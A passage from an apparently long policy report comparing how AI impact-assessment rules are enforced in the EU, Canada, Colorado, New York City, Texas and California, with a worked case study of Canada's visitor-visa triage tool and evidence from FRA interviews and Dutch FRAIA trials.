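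Systems that the AI Office supervises are an exception. The Office can apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to a breach of any provision that applies to a company it supervises, even one missing from the list in Article 99. But it supervises a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. For example, a technology group might use a hiring tool, built on its own language model, to recruit for its private hospitals. If the hospitals had to do a FRIA and skipped it, the AI Office could fine them, unless one of the exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors applied. A rival hospital that bought the same tool would answer to a national authority under national penalties, though nothing about the applicants seems to justify the difference.

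An authority that suspects a deployer of skipping its FRIA should probably start by requesting the assessment. The fine for misleading information applies only to replies to a request, so it would clearly cover a misleading answer to the authority's questions but may not cover a careless form that the deployer sent in unprompted.

The public may not see the full assessment in either case. Annex VIII of the Act requires public authorities to put a summary of the FRIA's findings in the EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go in a non-public section.

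### The delay

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

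| High-risk systems | Date by which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| New Annex III systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were on the market before the rules applied | Only after a significant change in design |

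The delay covers only part of the Act. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the original bans have applied since February 2025 and the transparency duties in Article 50 since August 2026. New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The last row of the table matters most in the long run, because a provider can keep selling an old model unchanged. The exemption in Article 111 also covers "operators", which include deployers. Under that wording, a private bank that adopts an old credit-scoring model in 2029 appears not to need a FRIA, while a bank that adopts a new and perhaps better model does need one.

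The official case for delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that enforcing the rules on the original date would have raised costs without good reason. A vendor can't easily show that its data are "sufficiently representative" if nobody has agreed how to measure that. A vendor that guesses may have to redo the work when the standard comes out. A company also needs a working authority to answer its questions.

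EDRi replies that the EU should have dealt with these problems by funding guidance and supervision. It objects that the Commission relied on meetings with industry and produced no proper impact assessment of the changes. Companies still have to prepare for the rules, while people in schools, workplaces and asylum procedures go without the promised protection. EDRi also fears that companies will learn from this to oppose the next set of duties just before they apply.

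The official case for postponement is fairly convincing for the technical requirements on providers but much weaker for FRIAs. A city can establish that its appeals office has four staff without a European standard on robustness. Without the providers' duties in force, it would have had less information from its vendor, but an incomplete assessment is better than none when the system is already denying people benefits. Legislators could have let the FRIA requirement take effect for public authorities and postponed the rest.

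The new dates are fixed, which helps companies plan, but the standards may be late again. The amendments require the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time but specify no consequence if it doesn't, so companies may have the same argument for delay in the autumn of 2027.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board issues Canada's directive to federal departments, and an assistant deputy minister in each department is normally responsible for complying. If a department doesn't comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure it considers appropriate within the limits of the Financial Administration Act. A separate framework lists consequences for institutions and individual officials. The directive sets no fines, which would achieve little because one part of the government would be paying another.

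Finding out about a breach is the harder problem. In the April 2023 text of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists the duties of the government's Chief Information Officer, who looks after the policy. These include giving guidance, maintaining the questionnaire and working with other governments and sectors, but not checking whether departments comply.

In autumn 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible official approve a summary of how each system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. It also proposed clarifying the Chief Information Officer's role in monitoring. The aim was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat previously had no routine way to verify it.

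A signed summary would make one official answerable for a bad assessment. But nobody would write a summary for a system that the department had never recognised as covered. Outsiders are now more likely to notice such a system because they can compare the published assessments with the government's register of AI systems.

Someone refused a benefit can challenge the refusal, and the department has to explain how to do so. This remedy is for a bad decision, and it is available whether or not the department followed the directive. Canadian courts generally treat internal policies as relevant to whether a decision was fair or reasonable, but not as law. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected that immigration software had contributed to the refusal. The Federal Court said that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to judge whether it was reasonable,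 regardless of whether anyone had used AI.

It is unclear whether any court has overturned a decision because a department broke the directive. The directive could still help an applicant indirectly, because it requires departments to document automated decisions and, at the higher impact levels, to explain refusals. A record of what the software recommended is more useful to the applicant's lawyer than a standard letter.

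### Colorado's repealed act

Colorado nearly became the first American state to require impact assessments from private companies for many kinds of decision. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, education and health care. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, the Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year.

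Colorado's AI act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it. Industry complained that the duties were unworkable and would fall hardest on small firms. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's. In April 2026, X.AI sued to block the act, and the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law. The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so no company ever had to complete an assessment under the original act.

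The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the detailed rules by then. It doesn't mention AI or discrimination, and it drops the assessments. A company that uses automated technology to influence an important decision must tell people beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can ask to see the data, correct mistakes and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

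These rights could help someone whom a tool rejected because it misread a date on her CV, but they are much less useful against bias. If the tool wrongly rejects 16% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men, each woman who asks for a review sees only her own data, all of which may be correct. An annual assessment would at least have given the company an occasion to compare the two groups, though a careless company could have missed the difference.

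Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Companies must also keep records for three years after each decision, including which version of the technology they used. An investigator could use those records to look for a pattern that no individual applicant could see.

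### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most useful test of a legal duty to assess private companies' AI, because it has applied since July 2023 and outsiders have studied the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) describes the law as prohibiting employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have had it audited for bias and given the required notices.

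The auditor must be independent and repeat the audit every year. The main measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get an interview, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't require any particular result.

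The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers using the same tool can have different duties. A manager who wants to avoid an audit could decide that the score counts slightly less than the interview, and an outsider would have no way of checking.

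Wright and colleagues studied compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers.

| | Employers | With a bias audit | With a notice to applicants |
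|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt or might have hidden the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Some employers might have sent their notices by email, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

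The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, up to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching for every published audit turned up 116, in 44 reports. The search found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98% use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so this comparison doesn't give a violation rate either.

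The published results look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search.

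The duty to publish works best for employers with good audit results, because those with bad results have a reason to hide them. If the city treated the missing audit as one violation a day, the highest fine would be 365 × $1,500 = $547,500 a year. Publishing a low ratio on the company's own website could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the company far more.

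Good ratios may not be reliable either. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the ratio could often be below 0.8 if the missing data were included. Some audits also used test data instead of data from the employer's own applicants. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so if an employer replaced last year's audit with a new one, the old figures would disappear.

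The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

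The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and where the companies had posted the results. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has fully investigated the potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

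DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of tools, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to research why complaints were so rare.

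That refusal undermines much of the rest, because rejected applicants are least likely to know that software ranked them when the employer has illegally given no notice. Since the city waits for them to complain, it is least likely to contact the worst offenders. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, particularly when most of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted.

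Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), with a new commissioner and more money and staff, but it is describing the agency's enforcement in general. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Contracts, defences and promises

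A voluntary framework can become partly enforceable when another law or a contract refers to it. Procurement is the simplest case. Canada's directive doesn't bind software vendors, but it requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to let outside experts examine it. The department has to ask for these rights before it signs, and a vendor that wants the contract has to accept them. If the vendor later refuses access, the department can sue for breach of contract, which is easier to prove than a breach of a transparency principle.

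Some states give companies a legal advantage for following NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026 and enforced by the state attorney general, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

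The Texas defence gives a personnel director a better argument for paying for a bias test. But "substantially" complying is hard to define when every part of the framework is optional. A court would have to decide whether a company that applied 20 of NIST's 72 subcategories had done enough. The defence also refers to the latest version of the profile, so a revision by NIST could change what counts as a defence in Texas. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar defence for companies that followed NIST, but it disappeared with the act.

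California has gone further and made a form of assessment compulsory. Under regulations that its privacy agency completed in 2025, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before they use personal data in certain ways, including to automate significant decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. For activities that began before 2026, they have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The first reports to the agency are due by April 2028, and an executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the business did the assessments. Putting one named person at risk may encourage compliance more than a fine the company could treat as a cost, but it is too early to know.

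Six of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made voluntary commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors might start work before those standards are set.

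New York's experience suggests checking whether the accord's auditors will publish their findings even when the results are bad, since some employers there paid for audits and kept them private. Another question is whether the auditors can see the systems themselves and not just the companies' descriptions of them. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer politically, but it breaks no law unless its public statements about the audit mislead customers or investors.

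### Which kinds of force have produced compliance?

Nobody has measured compliance the same way across these frameworks, so the numbers can't be used to rank them. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, and Colorado's assessment requirements never took effect. Companies may have improved their systems in preparation, but there is no good evidence of how many did.

Duties to publish have produced the clearest results. New York's law produced 116 public audits in its first 16 months, few of which would probably have existed without it. Canadian departments published 22 assessments in five years under a directive with no fines. Researchers can count publications more easily than other effects, so this evidence may understate the effect of other kinds of force. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in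 New York because of the law. Its website looked the same as that of an employer ignoring the law.

Publicity can also change what companies do without a legal duty. The companies in the Gender Shades audit improved their face classifiers after outsiders published the error rates. But that audit named the companies and measured their products, while most voluntary frameworks let a company choose what to disclose. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged to use the new Hiroshima reporting form had done so by the end of November 2026. Pledges evidently produce some reports, but a company that doesn't send one faces little more than embarrassment.

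Higher fines alone probably wouldn't have changed much in New York. An employer that doesn't expect to be checked has little reason to care whether the maximum fine is $1,500 or $15,000 a day, and a larger fine might persuade more employers to decide their tools are exempt. The AI Act is better designed in this respect, because a provider that exempts a system from the high-risk rules has to register it. An authority with few staff could start from that list, although it would omit providers that never register.

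New York could do something similar at little cost. It could require every large employer to post either a bias audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with a sentence explaining why. An employer that posted neither would be breaking the law, and a member of the public could prove it online in half an hour.

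## What would each framework show about the same visa-triage system?

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses software to sort visitor-visa applications from abroad and to approve part of the simplest ones. The system is a good test case because IRCC has published its impact assessment, and researchers have compared that assessment with applicants' accounts. Applying the other frameworks to it is an exercise, because the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework don't bind IRCC, and Canada's support for the OECD principles is a political commitment.

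### How the tool works

An applicant for a visitor visa has to pass two checks, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility includes whether the person is likely to leave Canada on time, and admissibility covers matters such as security, crime and health. The tool can approve an applicant's eligibility, but it cannot reject it or decide admissibility.

IRCC started in 2018 with two models, one for online applications from China and one for those from India. In January 2022 it updated both and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2024). The country an application comes from therefore determines which model sorts it.

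The steps below come from *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), which draws on interviews with officials about the first two models. IRCC says the third model works the same way.

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out applications that need a closer look, for example because of a criminal record or a missing consent letter for a child travelling alone. These go straight to an officer.
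2. Rules produced by machine learning sort the rest into three tiers.
3. In Tier 1, the simplest, the system approves eligibility. A typical case is a returning visitor with a good travel history. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision.
4. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer decides on both eligibility and admissibility.

The machine-learning rules come from a decision tree, which splits past applications with a series of yes-or-no questions until each group has a fairly predictable outcome. The software tries millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and keeps those that reliably led to the same decision, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which uses records released under access-to-information law. An invented example is "if the applicant has visited Canada before, left on time and has a steady job, approve".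 IRCC keeps the real rules secret to prevent fraud, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

Each day, IRCC sends 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers who don't know that the system has approved them. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the system 99% of the time up to February 2020. This is a good test for wrongful approvals, but it can't detect when the model puts a straightforward applicant in Tier 2 and the applicant waits longer for an officer.

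### The published assessment and the peer review

IRCC published its algorithmic impact assessment on 21 January 2022. The score put the system at Level II (moderate impact), as IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) confirms.

IRCC chose the lowest rating, "little to no impact", for the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sets out IRCC's reasons: the system sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows immigration law. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on every application. They don't see the rules or the system's analysis, so neither should influence them.

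The question on the form is about the impact of "the decision" on people's rights, as worded in the Government of Canada's published assessment of a similar tool for work permits. IRCC answered a narrower question about the impact of the tool. It agreed elsewhere on the form that the stakes of the decisions were very high, but it rated the impact on rights, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", largely because the tool can't refuse anyone.

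That reasoning assumes that wrongful refusal is the only harm that matters, but a sorting tool also affects how long people wait. The work-permit form lists faster decisions as a benefit, but none of its impact questions covers delays for applicants the tool doesn't select. The 2025 questionnaire covers people a system wrongly overlooks, so a new assessment might identify these delays.

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. Das and colleagues report that it called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", praised the decision tree for its transparency and endorsed retraining the models every three months. It also examined how the team had handled the small number of refusals in the data. A model trained mostly on approvals can look accurate by approving nearly everyone, so the team had used only some of the approvals. The Council suggested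 trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. A team member told Nalbandian that a less transparent model had performed only slightly better.

The review dates from 2018, so it can't have covered the third model, which was introduced in 2022. The Government of Canada warns in its record of the assessment that the review doesn't deal with everything in the directive, which was issued later. Nalbandian also objects that the Council is part of the government, which was in effect assessing itself. The directive allows this, because a federal expert counts as a peer reviewer.

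Conditions have also changed since the review. Refusals were a small minority in the data the Council examined, but IRCC refused 39% of visitor-visa applications worldwide in 2023 and 51% in the first eight months of 2025, according to its *Management of Expired and Cancelled Visas* (2025). Retraining the models every three months should help them keep up, but the Council's endorsement isn't evidence that IRCC has kept to that schedule.

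### What applicants wrote

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts written between June 2021 and September 2025 on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped posts with similar numbers into 42 clusters. Three clusters were specifically about visitor visas, and covered refusals, waiting times, and when and how to apply. The researchers read and coded the posts in these three clusters by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the corpus.

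The study describes three asymmetries between IRCC's account and the applicants' experience.

The "epistemic" asymmetry is a gap in knowledge, because an auditor can follow a decision tree that an applicant never sees. One post described a traveller who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for it. The stated reason for refusal was insufficient finances, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?" More generally, applicants compared bank balances and property to guess what IRCC wanted.

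The "jurisdictional" asymmetry is about where people apply from. IRCC presents the procedure as uniform, but applicants wondered whether their passport, a US visa or the choice of visa office made a difference.

The "temporal-relational" asymmetry is about how waiting affects families. A pregnant woman in Canada wanted her parents there for the birth in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she feared another refusal would harm their later chances. IRCC's assessment treats refusals as reversible because people can apply again, but a visa in January wouldn't have brought her parents to the birth.

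The study is much better evidence of what applicants don't know than of how the software affects them. Its most serious limit is that Das and colleagues had no access to the system's decisions. Nobody can tell from a Reddit post which tier an application was in, or whether an officer would have taken just as long without the tool. People also choose whether to post, and someone who got a visa in two weeks has less reason to write than someone still waiting after six months. Das and colleagues don't treat the posts as representative, and they couldn't retrieve deleted ones. One post they quote is about a second permit for a job offer, which doesn't sound like a visitor visa.

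### What IRCC's own figures add

IRCC's records lend some support to the applicants' suspicions about nationality. In a May 2025 briefing, IRCC (2025) told its minister that the level of screening depends largely, though not solely, on nationality, and that it had "adjusted its use of automation on certain visitor applicants" from summer 2024. In another briefing, IRCC (2025) mentions "changes to risk triaging" for high-risk countries in the same period and says that more refusals followed. IRCC refused 81% of Indian applications that December. IRCC does not name this tool in either briefing, and officers received new guidance at the same time, so the rise in refusals may have little to do with the software.

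Documents about another IRCC tool, which sorts applicants to a youth work programme, are more specific. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) reports that immigration lawyers learned that country of origin and travel history affected the sorting from an analysis of the tool's effects by gender, age and other characteristics. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that no independent review has examined whether the visitor-visa tool's outcomes are uneven. IRCC told the outlet that its officers assess applications fairly "regardless of country of origin".

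The evidence on delay is mixed. IRCC reported that it met its 14-day target for processing visitor visas in only 27% of cases in 2024. Its processing time had reached 143 days by February 2025, but it expected new applicants to wait only 45 to 55 days. The 143-day figure probably reflects IRCC clearing old files, since the backlog had more than halved in six months.

The tool may well have shortened the average wait. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says that the tool makes eligibility checks on simple files 87% faster. Applicants in Tiers 2 and 3 could also gain if officers spend the time they save on harder cases, but if IRCC moves those officers to other work, only Tier 1 gains.

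A refused applicant can ask IRCC to reconsider, apply to the Federal Court for judicial review or go to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. According to Meurrens Law, the court held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms to process applications is not in itself procedurally unfair. These routes do little to help applicants contest the triage itself. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role.

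### Under the AI Act

If an EU country's immigration ministry built and used the same tool, the tool would count as AI because it learned its sorting rules from data. Helping officials examine visa applications is a listed high-risk use.

The ministry might claim the exemption by arguing that the tool only prepares files for officers. That would be hard to defend for Tier 1, where the tool itself decides that an applicant is eligible. The tool also uses personal data to predict whether someone will qualify, which is very likely profiling, and profiling rules out the exemption.

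Canada is more lenient about tools that only sort applications. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says an assessment isn't required if a tool neither makes nor recommends a decision, and it marks the assessment as "Not required" for a tool that triages visitor-visa applications made inside Canada. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's broad scope, because a tool that recommends nothing can still affect people through which officers see their files and in what order.

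The EU ministry would be both provider and deployer. As provider, it would have to examine its training data for bias, test the tool, write the technical documentation and, most likely, assess the tool's conformity itself. As deployer, it would have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). If it had used the tool since 2018 without significantly changing the design, it would have until August 2030 to comply.

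The most useful part of the FRIA would be the list of people likely to be affected and the specific risks to each group. A proper list could hardly leave out relatives who are waiting, people with urgent reasons to travel, and nationalities that officers have often refused. For the pregnant woman, the ministry would have to consider the right to family life and whether anything could make up for a late visa. The FRIA must also describe how people can complain, so the ministry would find it difficult to overlook the lack of any way to question a triage result. The form would make it harder for a careless ministry to write that the risk is low because the tool never refuses anyone, but it wouldn't prevent this.

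Nationality needs more care because visa law openly treats nationalities differently, so a gap between two countries isn't proof of unlawful discrimination. The ministry should separate the differences that the law requires from any that the model adds. For example, two applicants might need the same visa and have similar jobs, savings and travel records. If the model sends one to Tier 2 because officers used to refuse more people from her country, it repeats those officers' judgement without anyone having checked whether they were right.

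The public would probably learn less than it does in Canada. The ministry would send the FRIA's results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities normally also have to put a summary of the findings in the EU database, but not for migration systems. An applicant could complain to that authority. She could also request an explanation of a refusal, but the ministry might reply that an officer made the decision and that it wasn't based on the tool's output.

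### In a NIST risk file

Under the NIST framework, IRCC could list delay as a harm in its risk file without first connecting it to a legal right. It would identify who is delayed (Map), compare delays across groups (Measure), and decide what to do about any gap (Manage).

A sensible test would start with applicants whom officers approved without asking for further documents, since their applications turned out to be straightforward. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 such applicants come from each of two countries, and those in Tier 1 wait 30 days while the others wait 100.

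| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In Tier 1 | 600 | 300 |
| In Tiers 2 and 3 | 400 | 700 |
| Average wait | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 58 days | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 100 = 79 days |

Applicants from country B wait three weeks longer on average. Comparing refusal rates in this group would show no difference, because everyone in the table gets a visa. IRCC's daily check could still show 99% agreement, because it covers only Tier 1. If IRCC had set a two-week limit on this difference in waiting times beforehand, it would have to retrain the model or give more officers' time to Tier 2.

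The file should also cover the tool's influence on officers. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse once an application is flagged as high-risk. According to IRCC's assessment, officers don't receive the system's analysis. But they can presumably tell when an application has no automatic approval, because IRCC trains them not to treat the lack of one as a recommendation to refuse.

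The daily check is somewhat reassuring because officers approved 99% of Tier 1 applicants even when they didn't know about the automatic approval, so the lack of one doesn't seem to discourage them from approving easy cases. Borderline cases could be different. IRCC could test this by giving copies of the same Tier 2 files to two groups of officers and telling only one group the tier.

Such a file would probably be the best evidence of the four, if IRCC chose to run these tests. Nobody outside IRCC would have a right to see the results, and an applicant from country B couldn't use the framework to demand a faster decision.

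### Under the OECD principles

An assessor could test traceability as with the hospital's CV-sorting tool, by asking IRCC to reconstruct a random sample of refusals. For each application, IRCC would need to show which version of the model sorted it, which tier it went to, how long it waited and what the officer did next. The assessor would then check how much of this the applicant could find out, since the principles also cover transparency.

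IRCC might do well on the first test, since its assessment describes audit trails and logs of changes and overrides. It would probably do badly on the second, because Ansari's account suggests that refused applicants would struggle to learn what the tool did with their files, even though they receive written reasons.

IRCC could reply that it publishes its assessments and has a public register of its AI, and that fraudsters would exploit the rules if it released them. The risk of fraud is a good reason to keep the rules secret, but a poor reason not to tell an applicant that software sorted her file and that the file didn't qualify for automatic approval. The principles don't resolve whether she should be told, and they provide no process for her to complain.

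### The four results compared

Only the first row describes an assessment that IRCC has carried out.

| Framework | Evidence required | What it might find that the Canadian form missed | Who would see it | What an applicant could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessment | Mostly closed answers, with reasons for the impact ratings; a peer review | Not applicable | The public, except for the rules and many supporting documents | Ask for reconsideration or go to court over a refusal, but not formally challenge the triage |
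| EU AI Act with a FRIA | Technical file, data checks and tests; risks to each affected group; oversight and complaint arrangements | Harm to families from delay; bias that the model learned from past refusals | The ministry and the authority; no summary in the EU database | Complain to the authority; perhaps obtain an explanation |
| NIST risk file | Whatever tests IRCC chose, ideally waits by tier and country and a trial of officers' reactions | The size of any gap in waiting times; influence on borderline decisions | IRCC, unless it published the file | Nothing under the framework |
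| OECD principles | No set evidence; an assessor could ask IRCC to trace a sample of decisions | Applicants' inability to learn how the tool sorted them | Whoever IRCC chose to tell | Nothing under the principles |

IRCC could answer the questions about delay and nationality without adopting another framework. It presumably records each application's tier, country and dates, so it could calculate waiting times for straightforward applicants and attach them to its next Canadian assessment. Fraudsters might use figures for individual countries to learn where automatic approval is most common, so IRCC could publish figures for groups of countries and give the full version to a reviewer outside the government.

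## What happens when organisations carry out these assessments?

The visa form is one assessment by one department, and the broader evidence is limited. Researchers have interviewed developers, watched officials work through templates and read public registers, but they have rarely measured whether an AI system treated people better after an assessment. The most informative case is Amsterdam, which thoroughly assessed a model for detecting welfare fraud, tried it on real applications and then abandoned it.

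In an early classroom experiment, Johnson and Heidari (2023, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*) gave 38 university students roles such as product manager and had them work in teams to complete one of three existing templates for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change how the students saw the system's risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with them. But the students had no product to launch and no manager to please, so the study doesn't show what a company would do after completing an assessment.

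### Interviews in five countries

The EU's rights agency, FRA, carried out 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, 26 with organisations that develop or use AI and 12 with outside experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. More of them knew about discrimination than in the agency's 2020 research, but other rights hardly came up. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security.

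One company was developing software to identify asylum seekers' dialects. Its representative saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the software's evidence might influence the asylum decision. The company already had the information it needed to recognise the risk, so a form with a direct question about the right to asylum might have been enough to reveal it.

A form wouldn't have helped in every case. One employer had measured its system's bias by gender and age, which made staff more aware of the problem, but no new process or policy followed.

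FRA also found that organisations rely heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it. One interviewee, whose organisation develops and uses a system for social insurance claims, conceded that a caseworker might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion. An organisation could measure how often this happens by adding deliberately wrong suggestions to a test batch and counting how many staff correct.

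The interviews can't show that the AI Act's assessments will fail, because the duties didn't yet apply and the official template didn't exist. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, and the agency had trouble finding people willing to talk. Organisations that agreed to be interviewed may well be more careful than those that refused.

### Do assessors agree?

An assessment is hard to rely on if another competent team would reach a different conclusion about the same system. In some of FRA's interviews, people discussing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

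Some of their reasons had nothing to do with the Act. One interviewee thought a system wasn't high-risk because it didn't process personal data, and another because existing safeguards had ruled out any risk. Others applied the Act's exemption for minor tasks in different ways. Some thought their system might be exempt because a person made the final decision. But two people developing software that transcribes and summarises conversations for benefits caseworkers considered it high-risk, because it would contribute to decisions.

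The interviews are evidence that people disagree, but they do not show how often trained assessors would disagree if they had the same file. The interviewees knew different amounts about the systems and the law, and the Commission has since published draft guidelines with many examples.

Better guidelines won't settle every disagreement, because assessors can also choose different measures. One employer told the agency that ten measures of bias can give ten different results. The supermarket's hiring tool, for example, could look badly or only slightly biased, depending on the measure.

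Language models might make assessments more consistent. One deployer in education suggested that the EU provide an AI service that asks the people analysing a system's risks the right questions and produces an assessment. Such a service could easily remind a school about the right to education, but it would be less help with facts that nobody gives it. If a city doesn't mention that its appeals office has only four staff, the service could produce the same incomplete assessment every time, and this consistency might make the assessment look more reliable than it is. An organisation could also reword its answers until the rating improved, so an authority would need to see every version.

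### Fifteen trials in the Netherlands

The Dutch government has more experience than most with assessing algorithms' effects on rights. In 2021, Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 trials of it, mostly at public bodies such as city governments and the tax administration.

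In each trial, a facilitator led a group of three to 20 people through the questions. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Some groups had time left over, while others couldn't finish. One of the two facilitator teams found that groups often had time to discuss data quality and performance only in the abstract, when they needed to look more closely at the algorithm.

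Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise were pleasantly surprised. One said that it had "brought things to light that an organisation needs to take action on". In some cases the group found no effect on fundamental rights but did find other ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the project.

The trials also revealed weaknesses in the method:

- Most organisations found some questions unclear, so different teams could interpret them differently.
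- Several couldn't tell when an answer was good enough.
- Some hadn't considered beforehand what the assessment was for, including whether it would inform a decision to go ahead.
- Some invited only the staff they needed to answer the questions, which left nobody to ask critical ones.

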